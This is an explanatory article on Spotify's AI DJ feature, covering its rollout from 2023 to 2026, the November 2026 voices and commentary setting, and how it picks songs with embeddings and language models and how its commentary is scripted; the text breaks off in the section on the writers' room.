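# Spotify's AI DJ: its nine new voices, its quiet setting and how it works

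## What Spotify's DJ is and how it developed from 2023 to 2026

DJ is a feature of the music-streaming service Spotify. It plays an open-ended series of songs chosen for the listener, and a synthetic voice occasionally talks about the songs, the artists or the listener's habits. Only people who pay for Spotify Premium can use it. Spotify released DJ in the United States and Canada in February 2023. By November 2026 it was available in more than 95 countries and territories, according to International Business Times' *Spotify's AI DJ Gets Nine New Voices and a Quiet Mode* (2026).

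Spotify's DJ is modelled on a radio host rather than a club DJ, and it is not a tool for mixing tracks. Michigan Public's *Will Spotify's AI DJ make you listen longer?* (2024) compared it to radio, describing a warm voice that introduces some of the songs. In the same piece, Kelefa Sanneh, a staff writer at the New Yorker, remarked that people want a music service to give them everything that everyone likes and also only what they like themselves. DJ leans heavily towards individual taste. A radio station sends one programme to everybody, but two DJ subscribers who press play at the same moment can expect different songs.

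Spotify's AI DJ is easy to confuse with AI Playlist, a separate Spotify feature with a similar name. Spotify's *AI Playlist Is Rolling Out in Beta* explains that AI Playlist users type a description, such as music for a date night at home, review the tracks Spotify suggests and save the result. DJ instead produces a stream that Spotify keeps adjusting in response to the listener's feedback.

### A session from start to finish

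A session is one continuous period of listening to DJ. To start one, a subscriber searches for "DJ" in the Spotify app and presses play, according to *DJ evoluciona con solicitudes en español, peticiones por texto y recomendaciones personalizadas*, a 2025 announcement that Spotify issued in Spanish and English. The subscriber doesn't have to name a song, an artist or a mood, but the app offers three suggestions, like surf rock for a midday break, to anyone who wants a starting point.

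The DJ's voice speaks before any music plays. Emily Galloway, who was Spotify's head of product design for personalisation, told Spotify's newsroom that her team wrote a playful introduction in which the voice says it is an AI that doesn't set timers or turn on lights. This is useful to explain because people already use smart speakers for both tasks, and new listeners might expect the same from the DJ.

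A group of songs follows. At launch, Spotify said these might include recent releases the listener seems likely to enjoy, songs from a playlist they had on repeat the year before, or a favourite they haven't played for years. A few weeks later, Galloway told Spotify that one question her team asked when designing the feature was how to lead a listener through familiar and unfamiliar music together.

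When the group ends, the voice returns with more short commentary and another group begins. El Khyat (2026), in *Spotify's AI DJ can finally stop talking between songs*, says the commentary covers artists, genres and the listener's habits. In an example Spotify gave British and Irish listeners in May 2023, the voice might mention that the singer Arlo Parks had an album, *My Soft Machine*, coming out at the end of the month, and that she had recorded the song "Phoenix" with her friend and role model Phoebe Bridgers. A presenter on a music station could have read out the same item, but Spotify aims it at people whose listening suggests they would care.

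If the next group of songs doesn't suit the moment, the listener can press the DJ button in the bottom right-hand corner of the screen to switch to a different genre, artist or mood. Since 2025, listeners have also been able to use the button to make spoken or typed requests. A request can combine a genre, a mood, an artist and an activity, and Spotify's examples include electronic beats for a midday run and "cry-in-the-car songs". Requests for podcasts or audiobooks don't work. The DJ chooses songs based on the listener's history and preferences as well as the request, so two people may get different songs from the same request.

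The cycle then repeats until the listener stops. Spotify said on launch day that DJ's recommendations get better the longer someone uses it and reacts to what it plays. DJ had no public record at that point to check the claim against.

### The three parts

Spotify described DJ at launch as a combination of its existing personal recommendation technology, generative AI used by its music editors, and a synthetic voice. Later announcements repeated this description almost word for word.

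The songs come from a recommender, software that uses records of past behaviour to predict what a person will want next. Spotify had years of practice at this before DJ. Its Discover Weekly playlist, which gives each user a fresh set of songs every Monday, dates from 2015, according to Spotify. The main novelty of DJ in 2023 was therefore the talk rather than the personalised choice of songs.

Spotify said it used technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to produce the DJ's words, and that it gave this technology to editors who know particular genres well. In the launch announcement, Spotify called it only "generative AI", a broad term for systems that produce new text, images or sound. Since the output here is written facts about music, this probably means a language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Spotify presented the AI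 as a way for editors to spread their knowledge further, not as a replacement for them.

The DJ's voice comes from text-to-speech software, which turns written text into spoken audio. Spotify got its system by buying Sonantic in 2022. The first voice, known to listeners as X, imitates Xavier "X" Jernigan, Spotify's head of cultural partnerships. He had earlier co-hosted a Spotify morning show called *The Get Up*.

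These parts came together in 2023 and not sooner mostly because of cost. Galloway told Spotify's newsroom that a DJ of this kind would once have required thousands of writers, voice actors and producers. A radio presenter can write one link for the whole audience. When each listener hears a different sequence of songs, the same link fits very few of them, so the amount of writing and recording grows with the audience. Software that drafts text and reads it aloud removes most of that labour.

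### English first, then Spanish: 2023 and 2024

Spotify's earliest usage figures for DJ begin on 22 February 2023. The company called DJ a beta, meaning that it was still testing and changing the product, and released it gradually. In an interview a few weeks later, Spotify said that not all its users had DJ yet. At that time, DJ was available only in English and only on phones.

Spotify extended DJ to the United Kingdom and Ireland on 16 May 2023. It said it chose them because it had a team of music experts there, its engineers had developed some of the underlying technology in the region, and more people there had asked for DJ on social media than anywhere else. On 8 August it added 46 markets, for a total of 50. The published list has 51 names because it enters Antigua and Barbuda as two places. Nearly all the markets, from Jamaica to Nigeria to New Zealand, use English as an official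 or everyday language. Sweden, Spotify's home country, is the obvious exception. DJ still had only one voice, which spoke English, so it could not easily expand much further.

On 17 July 2024 Spotify introduced a second, Spanish-language voice called Livi, which takes its name and sound from Olivia "Livi" Quiroz Roa, a music editor in Mexico City. At the same time, Spotify opened DJ to Premium users in Spain and 17 Latin American countries. Listeners everywhere else that had DJ could also choose Livi, using a three-dot menu to switch between English and Spanish.

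Spotify knew that using one Mexican voice for the whole Spanish-speaking world was a compromise. In Axios' *Spotify launches Spanish language AI DJ, "Livi"*, Jernigan said that Livi would keep her Mexican identity and dialect while a team of writers, editors and others worked to bring in other ways of speaking Spanish. Quiroz Roa described Livi as a Mexican host whose recommendations and context would suit the listener's market.

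Spotify also used DJ's commentary to mark special occasions. In August 2023, DJ featured a month of commentary on the history of hip-hop for the genre's fiftieth anniversary. At the end of 2024, Spotify offered a special edition in English and Spanish tied to Wrapped, its annual summary of what each user has played. The voice talked listeners through their year in music, including how much time they had spent with DJ.

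### Requests and more languages: 2025 and 2026

For DJ's first two years, listeners could press a button to change the music but could not choose what came next. Spotify added spoken requests in May 2025, according to International Business Times. Listeners in more than 60 markets could then hold down the DJ button, wait for a beep and ask in English for what they wanted. A quick tap still skipped ahead. On 23 September 2025, Spotify extended spoken requests to Android Auto, Google's system for car screens, where drivers tap a button labelled "Talk to DJ".

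Later that year, Spotify added typed requests and requests in Spanish at the same time. The text of the announcement gives no date, but its sample requests (folk music for autumn, spooky songs for a Halloween party) suggest it came out in the autumn. Typing had been among the features fans requested most on social media, probably because few people want to talk to their phone on a train.

In the same year, Spotify let Premium subscribers in 51 markets play its catalogue inside rekordbox, Serato and djay, DJ software that people use to mix tracks for an audience. These programs have no connection with Spotify's DJ feature, though the shared term can cause confusion.

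Early in 2026 Spotify put a DJ button on the app's Home screen, starting with English in six countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Sweden and Ireland. With the button, listeners see DJ when they open the app instead of having to look for it. They can use it to start a session or go straight to a request, so a request can now begin a session as well as redirect one.

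On 18 March 2026 DJ reached eight more countries, including Japan and Poland, still only in English and Spanish. On 7 May Spotify added four languages, bringing the total to six. Spotify's *Your Personalized DJ Experience Is Expanding With 4 New Languages* introduced a voice for each: Maïa in French, Ben in German, Alex in Italian and Dani in Brazilian Portuguese. Each had a short character sketch, such as "warm and present, without trying too hard" for Ben. The Next Web (2026) reported that Spotify held more than 100 auditions to find them.

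Spotify tends to give the number of markets as a round minimum. Adding up the places it has named produces somewhat higher totals:

| Date | Markets added | Total named so far | Spotify's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | United States, Canada | 2 | none given |
| 16 May 2023 | United Kingdom, Ireland | 4 | none given |
| 8 August 2023 | 46 markets, mostly English-speaking | 50 | 50 |
| 17 July 2024 | Spain and 17 in Latin America | 68 | "more than 60" (2025) |
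| 18 March 2026 | Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Poland | 76 | none given |
| 7 May 2026 | Austria, Brazil, France, Germany, Italy, Portugal, South Korea, Switzerland "and more" | at least 84 | "over 75" |

The increase from "over 75" in May to more than 95 in November probably overstates the growth, since the true figure in May was already at least 84. Spotify was still calling DJ a beta at that point, more than three years after the launch.

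Despite these additions, each language still had only one voice. English-speaking listeners in October 2026 heard X, as the first American users had in February 2023, and the three-dot menu let them change only the language. Anyone tired of X could switch to Maïa or Livi, but would then hear the commentary in French or Spanish.

Listeners also couldn't turn off the commentary, though they could change the music as often as they liked, by button or by request. The French technology site Begeek wrote in *Le DJ IA de Spotify gagne de nouvelles voix* (2026) that what DJ had really been missing was more voices and a button to silence them. Spotify began adding both on 10 November 2026.

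## The nine new voices and the setting that turns off talk between songs

On 10 November 2026 Spotify announced nine new DJ voices, seven in English and two in Spanish, and a setting that turns off the commentary between songs. Listeners can still use the existing English voice, X, and leave the commentary on, but Spotify withdrew the existing Spanish voice, Livi, that same week.

### The nine voices

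In its announcement, Spotify gave each voice a first name, a country and a one-line character sketch, paraphrased here:

| Voice | Language | Accent | Spotify's description in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey | English | American | Relaxed and warm, with a slight drawl |
| Tess | English | American | Direct but welcoming, a little edgy, well informed |
| Lane | English | American (Southern) | Youthful and positive |
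| Sam | English | Australian | Sociable and fun, not too serious |
| Nell | English | British | Mellow, slower-paced and very knowledgeable |
| Declan | English | Irish | Straightforward, passionate, a bit of a music nerd |
| Nisha | English | Indian | Inviting, with infectious energy |
| Nico | Spanish | Mexican | Down to earth and good company |
| Fabi | Spanish | Mexican | Witty, friendly and a step ahead |

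Most of the sketches describe only how the voice speaks. Those for Tess, Nell and Declan also describe the voice as knowledgeable, which depends on its script. Spotify didn't say whether all nine voices read the same commentary or each has its own scripts. If the scripts are the same, Nell may sound better informed than Sam but give the listener no more information.

English went from one voice to eight, with accents from five countries. Spanish gained two voices, both Mexican, as Livi was. Spotify's work on other varieties of Spanish may have changed the wording of the commentary, but listeners in Madrid or Bogotá can still choose only Mexican accents.

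The countries in the table describe how the voices sound and don't limit who can use them. Spotify offered all the English and Spanish voices to Premium listeners wherever DJ is available, so a subscriber in Warsaw can pick Declan and one in Dublin can pick Fabi. Some coverage blurred this, including *Nuevas voces del DJ en español con inteligencia artificial de Spotify* (Méndez Sastoque, 2026), which presented the seven English voices as an update for the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia and India.

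### What happened to Livi

Spotify wrote that the new voices were joining X in an "expanded" selection and didn't mention Livi, the existing Spanish voice. A reader could reasonably have assumed that Spotify would offer Nico and Fabi alongside Livi.

Spotify replaced the Livi voice. Méndez Sastoque reported on 12 November that Premium users were the first to notice, that Spotify's customer-service account had confirmed the replacement, and that several users had replied to complain. Two days later, Díaz (2026) also reported, in *¿Qué pasó con DJ Livi de Spotify?*, that Spotify had withdrawn the voice and that many people were asking whether Livi still existed.

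Spanish therefore went from one voice to two. If Spotify didn't change the voices in its other languages, DJ went from six voices to fourteen: eight in English, two in Spanish, and one each in French, German, Italian and Brazilian Portuguese.

It is unclear why Spotify dropped Livi but kept X. Pacheco (2026), in *¿Qué pasó con DJ Livi de Spotify?*, reported that Olivia Quiroz Roa, the model for Livi, had left the company months before the change and that she questioned the use of AI in voice work. Her departure may have been the reason, but Livi remained in use for months after she left. An agreement over her voice might have expired, or Spotify might have wanted two new Spanish voices to launch with the English ones. Two days after the update, it was also unknown whether Livi would return, according to Méndez Sastoque.

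### What the commentary setting turns off

The new setting removes the talk between groups of songs. Spotify said the voice still gives a "brief" acknowledgement when the listener starts DJ and another after they press the DJ button to change the music. Spotify didn't say how long these acknowledgements last or whether they include facts about the songs.

Some press descriptions overstate what the setting does. Washenko (2026), in *Spotify adds new voices for its AI DJ*, told readers they could now listen to a DJ mix without the commentary. El Khyat wrote, more accurately, that listeners can turn off most of it. Several outlets called the setting "Quiet mode", which is a fair description, but Spotify's announcement refers only to a commentary setting or commentary controls.

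Reports also differ slightly on when the voice still speaks. Begeek wrote that it speaks at the start of a session and when the listener asks for different music, whereas Spotify mentioned pressing the DJ button. These mostly overlap, because listeners use that button both to make requests and to skip ahead. The voice probably still acknowledges a spoken or typed request, though Spotify didn't mention requests specifically.

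Spotify gave no reason for keeping the brief spoken acknowledgements. One practical use is to confirm that DJ has registered a button press when the listener may not be looking at the screen, such as while driving or cooking.

Spotify described the control as a simple switch. It mentioned no way to hear the voice less often, or to keep the facts about artists while dropping the remarks about the listener's habits. It also gave no sign that turning off commentary changes which songs DJ picks. Spotify has been more explicit about its Home screen controls, where hiding a recently played item doesn't affect future recommendations but marking something "Not interested" does.

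### A dinner party with commentary on and off

Spotify suggests using the setting at a dinner party, where the host wants background music without chatter competing with the conversation. If the host chooses Nell and runs DJ for three hours, it will play about fifty songs, assuming three and a half minutes a song.

With commentary on, the guests hear Nell's voice at the start of the session and then, according to El Khyat, every few songs. If that means every four songs, they hear it about a dozen times over the evening. They might welcome some of the talk, such as news of an album by a singer they have just been discussing. But DJ also comments on the listener's habits, and the host may not want a synthetic voice to announce what they had on repeat last year.

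With commentary off, the guests hear Nell speak only twice all evening. She gives a short acknowledgement at seven and another at half past eight, when the host presses the DJ button for something livelier. A host who starts DJ before anyone arrives and then leaves the button alone can keep the guests from hearing the voice at all. The drawback of turning commentary off is that anyone who wonders what is playing has to look at the phone.

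### Where to find the controls and who has them

Spotify told subscribers to open the app on a mobile device, search for "DJ" and tap the three-dot menu, where they can choose a voice and a commentary setting before pressing play. Listeners already used this menu to switch languages. In the Spanish-language app, the voices appear under "Elige tu DJ" ("Choose your DJ"), according to Méndez Sastoque. Spotify's instructions don't cover computers or car screens.

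The update is for Premium subscribers in countries that already had DJ. Spotify didn't say how many countries that is.

Not everyone received the update on the first day. Spotify said the voices and controls would "begin rolling out" on 10 November and gave no date for finishing. Méndez Sastoque cautioned that the release was gradual and that the voices might not all appear at once, which fits Spotify's wording better than Begeek's statement on 11 November that there was no need to wait for some vague later date. Subscribers who couldn't find the voices in the following days might only have needed to wait.

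French, German, Italian and Brazilian Portuguese got no new voices. When Spotify added these languages in May, Particle.news' *Spotify Expands AI DJ to Four New Languages, 75+ Markets* said that giving each a distinct voice made DJ feel more local. Spotify didn't mention these languages in November, so their existing voices, Maïa, Ben, Alex and Dani, are presumably unchanged.

The commentary setting probably does work in those languages. Spotify specified English and Spanish when it described the new voices, but it offered the setting to DJ users in general, in all existing markets, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil. Press coverage in France and Brazil weakly supports this. Begeek recommended the quieter mode to its French readers without any warning about language, and TecStudio's *Spotify amplia vozes do DJ com IA e deixa reduzir os comentários* (2026) mentioned the option to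 Brazilians in the same sentence as the English and Spanish voices. Neither outlet reported using the setting with Maïa or Dani. A subscriber in Paris can also listen to DJ in English, so the setting could be available in France without working in French.

### How reviewers received the update

Reviewers liked the quiet setting most. Begeek found the talk pleasant at first but less so for listeners who just want to set a mood and let the music run, and it considered the quieter mode the right adjustment. It judged the whole update well conceived, though not revolutionary. El Khyat compared the old interruptions to an app hosting its own radio show and wrote that Spotify had "apparently heard the complaints". Tom's Guide's *Spotify’s AI DJ just got 9 new voices* said listeners could "finally" reduce the chatter. All three articles appeared within two days of the announcement, so they are better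 evidence that the talk had annoyed people than that the setting works well over weeks of listening.

The voices got a more mixed response. Begeek argued that they were more than cosmetic, because a good recommendation falls flat when the listener dislikes the DJ's tone. Davies (2026), in *Spotify’s AI DJ is getting 9 new personas*, was less convinced. According to one headline on the article, DJ's "jarring" voice was about to change. According to another, the new personas wouldn't fix the feature's "biggest issue", which the headline didn't name. In Latin America, much of the early reaction was about the voice that was no longer available.

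In *Los DJ con IA de Spotify reafirman la importancia del talento*, González (2026) took Spotify's investment in virtual hosts as evidence that audiences still like having someone to accompany the music. González noted that some radio stations are nevertheless cutting presenters, centralising their operations and relying on voicetracking, in which presenters record their links in advance instead of presenting live. González asked why radio should stop paying for the people who give it an identity when streaming services are adding voices.

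That reading fits only half of the update, since Spotify also lets listeners turn off most of the talk. González is more persuasive on what human presenters can still offer, including personality, a bond with listeners and discussion of current events in their communities. Spotify is now competing on personality, with a character sketch for every new voice. It is much further behind on local knowledge, at least in Spanish, where the same two Mexican voices serve Spain and all of DJ's Latin American markets.

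## How DJ chooses songs and answers requests

Spotify has given no indication that changing DJ's voice or its commentary setting affects which songs it plays. But in 2024 it said that people who hear commentary are more likely to listen to a song they would otherwise have skipped. DJ adjusts to listeners' reactions, so someone who turns off the commentary might skip more songs and gradually get different ones.

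Spotify has never fully explained in public how DJ picks music. DJ's design lead has described how it ordered songs at launch, and Spotify's engineers have explained the methods the company uses more widely.

### From listening history to embeddings

DJ's song choices start with records of what people do in the app. Spotify (2021) said its recommendations in general draw on playlists, listening history, interactions with the app, the time of day and whether the person is on a phone or a computer. The company was then processing nearly half a trillion events a day. DJ presumably adds to these records, since pressing the DJ button suggests that the current music doesn't suit the listener.

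Spotify represents each listener and song as an embedding, a list of numbers, because years of plays and skips are hard to compare directly with a song. Similar listeners and songs have embeddings that lie close together. Shivam Verma, who leads the Spotify team that builds listener embeddings, explained the method in the talk *Personalization in the Era of LLMs* (Verma, 2025). The conference organiser lists the talk under 2025, but it covers products that Spotify released in 2026.

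Spotify's older model compressed the data about a listener into a short list of numbers, then rebuilt the data from that list. A close match meant the list had kept the important information. Spotify is now moving to a transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT. The new model learns from the order in which people play things and places listeners, songs and podcast episodes in one shared space, so software can measure how close a person is to a song. Verma's position in that space was next to a technology podcast.

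Spotify recalculates these embeddings every day for more than a billion people, including many who no longer use the app each month. A daily update can't reflect a song that somebody skipped a minute ago, so DJ probably adjusts within a session using a separate record of the latest plays and skips.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for how electronic, acoustic and energetic the music is. A listener who mostly plays electronic music might have the embedding (0.8, 0.1, 0.5). Real embeddings are far longer, and their individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

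To score a song, the software multiplies each of the listener's numbers by the song's corresponding number and adds up the results. A higher total, called the dot product, means a better match.

| Invented song | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, mellow electronic | (0.9, 0.0, 0.4) | 0.72 + 0.00 + 0.20 | 0.92 |
| B, quiet folk | (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.05 | 0.30 |
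| C, fast dance | (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.40 + 0.02 + 0.45 | 0.87 |
| D, loud rock | (0.1, 0.3, 0.8) | 0.08 + 0.03 + 0.40 | 0.51 |

Song A scores highest, with C close behind. If the listener then spends a few weeks playing folk, their embedding might move to (0.5, 0.6, 0.3), while the songs' embeddings stay the same. Song B would then score 0.67, ahead of C at 0.64 and A at 0.57.

### Finding candidates and ranking them

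Spotify has more than 100 million tracks, too many to examine closely each time somebody presses play. According to Verma, its recommenders have traditionally cut the catalogue from millions of items to a few hundred candidates, then ordered those with one or more ranking models. A quick measure such as the dot product is good enough to find candidates. The ranking models can take more factors into account because they handle far fewer songs.

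Verma said that Spotify uses this arrangement for the Home screen, personalised playlists, search, podcasts and advertising. Each product has generally had its own team and model, and some models are better than others. He didn't describe DJ's model.

At launch, DJ drew its songs largely from existing Spotify playlists. In *Spotify AI DJ*, an online portfolio, the feature's design lead describes more than 65,000 "content pools" taken from playlists such as Daily Mix, which is personal to each listener, and Today's Top Hits. Listeners previously had to open a Daily Mix to hear it, but DJ could take a few songs from it and have the voice introduce them.

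The designers also wrote sets of rules for using the pools. Each set specified which pools to draw on, how to filter or reorder the songs, and what to aim for, such as choosing songs relevant to the listener, helping them discover new music, avoiding duplicates and spacing out songs by the same artist. The team built a simple programming language so that a designer could write a set of rules, test it on a group of listeners and publish it without an engineer. Work that used to take weeks could take an afternoon. The first version of DJ contained 250,000 lines of these instructions.

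At least in 2023, people decided much of what DJ played. The recommender estimated what a listener would like, but designers had set the structure of the session in advance.

### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar music

DJ starts with music the listener knows, moves towards music they don't, includes something currently popular and then returns to familiar songs. In the design lead's example, DJ plays five tracks from a Daily Mix, mostly songs the listener loves, followed by some of their favourites from 2017. It then introduces a new pop artist and tells a little of the artist's story. The good songs at the start are meant to earn some of the listener's trust before DJ plays an unfamiliar one.

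Scores alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because song A, which the listener in the example has played forty times, would always rank above C, which they have never heard. A rule that reserves a place for new music allows C to be chosen even though it never has the highest score.

Rules of this kind are rather inflexible. They schedule something new for the third group of songs, whether or not the listener is in the mood for it. Spotify has since tested a more flexible method for podcasts, using a language model.

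### Codes that let a language model name a song

In *Text2Tracks*, Spotify researchers Palumbo, Penha and colleagues (2025) had a language model recommend songs by producing short codes for tracks, which worked better than writing out titles. Titles work badly in a large catalogue because many songs share the same one and spelling one out takes many steps.

These codes are called semantic IDs, and similar items have similar codes. Verma gave the example of the singers Ariana Grande and Bruno Mars, who are each represented by six codes. Their first two codes are the same because both make pop music, and the other four tell them apart.

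*Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make the codes. The software finds the closest match to an item's embedding in a list of 256 reference points, and that point's number becomes the first code. The software then subtracts the reference point from the embedding and matches the remainder against another list of 256, and so on until it has four codes.

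In the invented example, song A is (0.9, 0.0, 0.4). If the closest reference point is number 13, at (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), the first code is 13 and the remainder is (0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The next code describes that remainder, so each code adds finer detail. The language model needs only 1,024 new "words" (four lists of 256) to form about 4.3 billion combinations.

Two items can still have the same codes. D'Amico and colleagues then choose the most popular episode available to the listener. *Semantic IDs for Music Recommendation* (2025), which tested such codes on data from Spotify and its competitor Pandora, adds an extra number to tell the songs apart. Choosing the more popular item is simpler but gives a small advantage to items that are already well known.

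### The listener as a word in the prompt

A language model can't interpret the new codes without training. D'Amico and colleagues trained a small version of Llama, a model Meta lets others download and adapt, to translate between the codes and descriptions of podcast episodes. They then trained it to recommend episodes.

The model also needs information about the listener, but describing years of listening in words would make the prompt very long. Instead, the researchers convert the listener's embedding into the form the model uses internally for words and insert it into the prompt as if it were one more word. Everyone uses the same model, with a different "word" representing each listener in the prompt.

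The rest of the prompt includes the codes of recently played episodes and an instruction to recommend something either familiar or unfamiliar. Here "familiar" means a show the listener has tried but doesn't currently follow. Switching between the two words changes what the model recommends, so an app could vary how much new material it recommends from moment to moment.

To test this, D'Amico and colleagues measured how many of the episodes people went on to play were among the model's 30 suggestions. For shows the listener had never played, asking for unfamiliar shows improved the result by 11.8% over a model trained without the instruction. Asking for familiar shows improved it by 4.9% for shows they had played.

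The researchers then ran a 21-day A/B test, in which podcast listeners in English-speaking markets were randomly given either Spotify's usual recommendations on the Home screen or recommendations that also drew on the new model. Those whose recommendations used the model played 5.4% more from shows outside their current habits and 14.3% more from shows that were new to them. Overall engagement and satisfaction didn't fall.

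This is good evidence that the method helps people find podcasts. The evidence is weaker for music, because people replay favourite songs far more than old podcast episodes, and an unwanted song wastes only a few minutes. The experiment also kept Spotify's existing ranking model, which chose among the language model's suggestions and all the usual ones.

### Which of these methods DJ uses

Spotify has confirmed only some of these methods for DJ. It already uses language models to handle DJ requests, according to a Spotify Research post summarised by daily.dev, a site for software developers. The evidence for most of the remaining methods comes from other Spotify products.

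| Method | Where it is in use |
|---|---|
| Content pools and designers' rules for ordering songs | DJ at its 2023 launch; current use unknown |
| A language model that interprets requests | DJ |
| Listener embeddings | Recommendations and search across Spotify, so almost certainly DJ |
| Finding candidates, then ranking them | Home, playlists, search, podcasts and advertising; probably DJ |
| Semantic IDs with the listener's embedding in the prompt | Podcast recommendations |
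| Semantic IDs for songs | Research; not confirmed for DJ |

Verma showed the newer design recommending songs and podcast episodes, but the only use he described as already in production was recommending the next podcast episode. He expected it to spread to Spotify's other recommenders. Spotify's leaders described a similar plan at an investor event in May 2026, where they said the company would build a "large taste model", according to Axios' *Spotify bets on taste as differentiator in the AI era* (2026).

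*Just Ask for Music (JAM)* (Melchiorre, Escobedo and Epure, 2025) points out that high costs and delays limit the use of large language models in recommenders. Spotify is working on the problem, and in October 2026 it listed a new engineering post about its work with the chip company Nvidia on running such models.

The newer design would suit DJ particularly well because, in principle, one model could choose a song and write its introduction in the same output. *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (De Nadai, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to mix ordinary sentences with the codes of real catalogue items. It did better than specialised models on a catalogue of more than 10 million items, but the researchers tested it only on stored data, not with live users.

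### What happens to a request for running music

In Spotify's example, a subscriber asks for electronic beats for a midday run. If the subscriber speaks the request instead of typing it, speech-recognition software has to turn the recording into text.

A language model then interprets the words. The daily.dev summary calls Spotify's technique "orchestration", which generally means that a language model works out what somebody wants and passes the job to other software. Spotify's *You Say Search, I Say Recs* describes something similar for the search box, where a language model sends each query either to ordinary search or to the recommender. A song title can go to search, but "new releases for me" needs information about the person.

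The running request also needs the recommender, because it doesn't name a song. "Electronic" gives a genre, but the software has to infer from "run" that the music should be energetic. "Midday" probably adds little.

DJ next uses the listener's listening history, which some requests require. Another of Spotify's examples asks for indie tracks the listener has never heard, so DJ has to check what they have already played. Spotify hasn't said how much weight the history gets when it conflicts with the request. Someone who normally plays only folk and asks for electronic music might get gentle, folk-like electronic songs, or just popular ones.

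Finally, DJ replaces the upcoming songs with a new group and the session continues.

Spotify also uses listening behaviour to improve how its language models choose music. According to daily.dev, in one method Spotify trains a separate model to predict which results people will prefer, then uses those predictions to adjust the language model. Spotify reported a 4% increase in listening time from this kind of training, apparently for AI Playlist and not for DJ.

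### How Deezer turns a request into a playlist

Deezer, a French competitor of Spotify with about 16 million users, has published a fuller account of a similar feature, Text2Playlist. The tool makes a finished playlist from a written description, but like DJ it has to turn a vague phrase into particular songs. *Text2Playlist* (Delcluze, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) explains each step.

First, a language model converts the request into tags, the labels that Deezer uses to describe its catalogue. Some tags come directly from the words of the request and others from what those words imply. For example, "I want music from the 90s for work" becomes "90s" and "Focus". The request for running music might produce "electronic" and an energetic mood.

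Deezer then retrieves tracks with matching tags. Music experts assigned some of the tags, and software added others by analysing the sound of the tracks and the playlists that users had put them in. Of the four invented songs, this step would keep A and C and drop the folk and rock songs, however much the listener liked them.

Deezer then personalizes the list by comparing the remaining tracks' embeddings with the listener's and putting the closest tracks at the top. It uses cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of the two embeddings, so a song can't score well just because its numbers are large. Song A scores about 0.98 and song C about 0.87, so A stays ahead.

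A language model then rechecks the list against the original request. It is instructed to favour the tracks that fit the request best, and also to consider the variety of artists and the overall quality of the playlist. In the example, this step could put C ahead of A, because C is faster and better for running, even though A is closer to the listener's taste.

Deezer applies the request before the listener's taste, so a folk fan who asks for electronic music should get electronic music. A system that started with the listener's favourites could easily choose folk instead.

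Deezer released Text2Playlist to 5% of its paying subscribers in July 2024 and to 20% in October. Users went back to 45% of the generated playlists in the following days, compared with 27% of playlists made by hand. This is encouraging but isn't a fair test of quality, because the people who tried the new tool may have been unusually keen, and some people make playlists by hand for a later occasion. Delcluze and colleagues found that users often had to reword their requests.

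"Chill" and "Party" made up nearly half of all the moods people requested. Spotify has reported similarly broad tastes among DJ users, with country, hip-hop and rock among the most popular genres. A system that handles a few dozen common requests well could therefore satisfy many people even if it handles unusual requests badly.

### Repetition, narrow choices and classical music

Repetition is a common complaint about DJ. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I dismissed Spotify’s AI DJ for years* gave up on it partly because it kept returning to the same songs and genres. Much later, the reviewer tried it again, found it better, and credited having listened to a wider range of music in the meantime. This is only one person's experience, and Spotify may also have improved DJ over that period. But the explanation fits the way embeddings work, because a recommender that looks for music similar to a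 narrow listening history tends to pick more of the same.

Repetition can also reinforce itself, because people's listening history partly reflects what the app recommended earlier. D'Amico and colleagues had this problem with podcasts, where familiar shows were more common in the data than new ones. They limited how often any single episode could appear in the training data and gave more weight to plays that came from random or exploratory recommendations. Spotify hasn't said whether it does the same for DJ.

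But DJ does introduce people to new music. Its design lead wrote that it became the second-largest source of music discovery among Spotify's playlists, but didn't explain how Spotify measured this. Both accounts could be true, because a feature with a large audience can produce many discoveries in total and still bore some of its listeners.

Prompted Playlist, a related Spotify feature, has had a similar fault. It makes a playlist from a detailed written request and can update it every day or week. Platformer's *How a new AI tool fixed my single biggest problem with Spotify* describes a request for songs the writer had played at least 20 times but not in the past two months. The first result included about half of *Carrie & Lowell*, a Sufjan Stevens album the writer had fallen asleep to almost every night for a year. The songs met the conditions, but the playlist was dull. Adding "Please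 don't repeat albums" to the request fixed the problem.

Spotify has responded to such problems mainly by giving listeners more control. Molly Holder, its head of personalisation, told Platformer that users ask for this all the time. Premium subscribers, for example, can now keep a song out of their recommendations for 30 days. These controls help people who know what is wrong and are willing to correct it, but DJ appeals to listeners because it takes little effort.

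DJ is also likely to handle requests for complete classical works poorly. A symphony usually has four movements, which streaming services list as separate tracks and listeners expect to hear in order. DJ's launch rules kept music by the same artist apart, which is sensible for pop but would break up a symphony. Spotify lists genres, moods, artists and activities as requests DJ can handle, but not named works, so the list covers a request for Beethoven but not for his whole Seventh Symphony. Anyone who wants the whole piece is better off searching for a recording and playing the album.

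## How DJ's commentary is written

After DJ picks a group of songs, it introduces them with a few sentences of commentary. Software gathers facts about the artist and the listener, and a language model turns them into a short script. Spotify's editors shape the result largely through examples and rules they write in advance, since they couldn't approve every remark individually.

In the slides *GenAI in Spotify*, Spotify researcher Konstantina Palla gives examples of three kinds of remark: a story about an artist who has just performed in the listener's city, news that a song is gaining popularity worldwide, and a suggestion that a track suits a rainy afternoon. The concert remark is much riskier than the rainy-afternoon one because it depends on an accurate list of events and the listener's location, while the other could hardly be proved wrong.

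### The writers' room

For the 2023 launch, Spotify set up what it called a Writers' Room. J.J. Italiano, then Spotify's head of global hits, told Spotify's newsroom that the group combined music experts, culture experts, data curators, scriptwriters and generative AI. He didn't say who did what, but presumably the experts and curators supplied reliable material and the scriptwriters made it sound natural when spoken.

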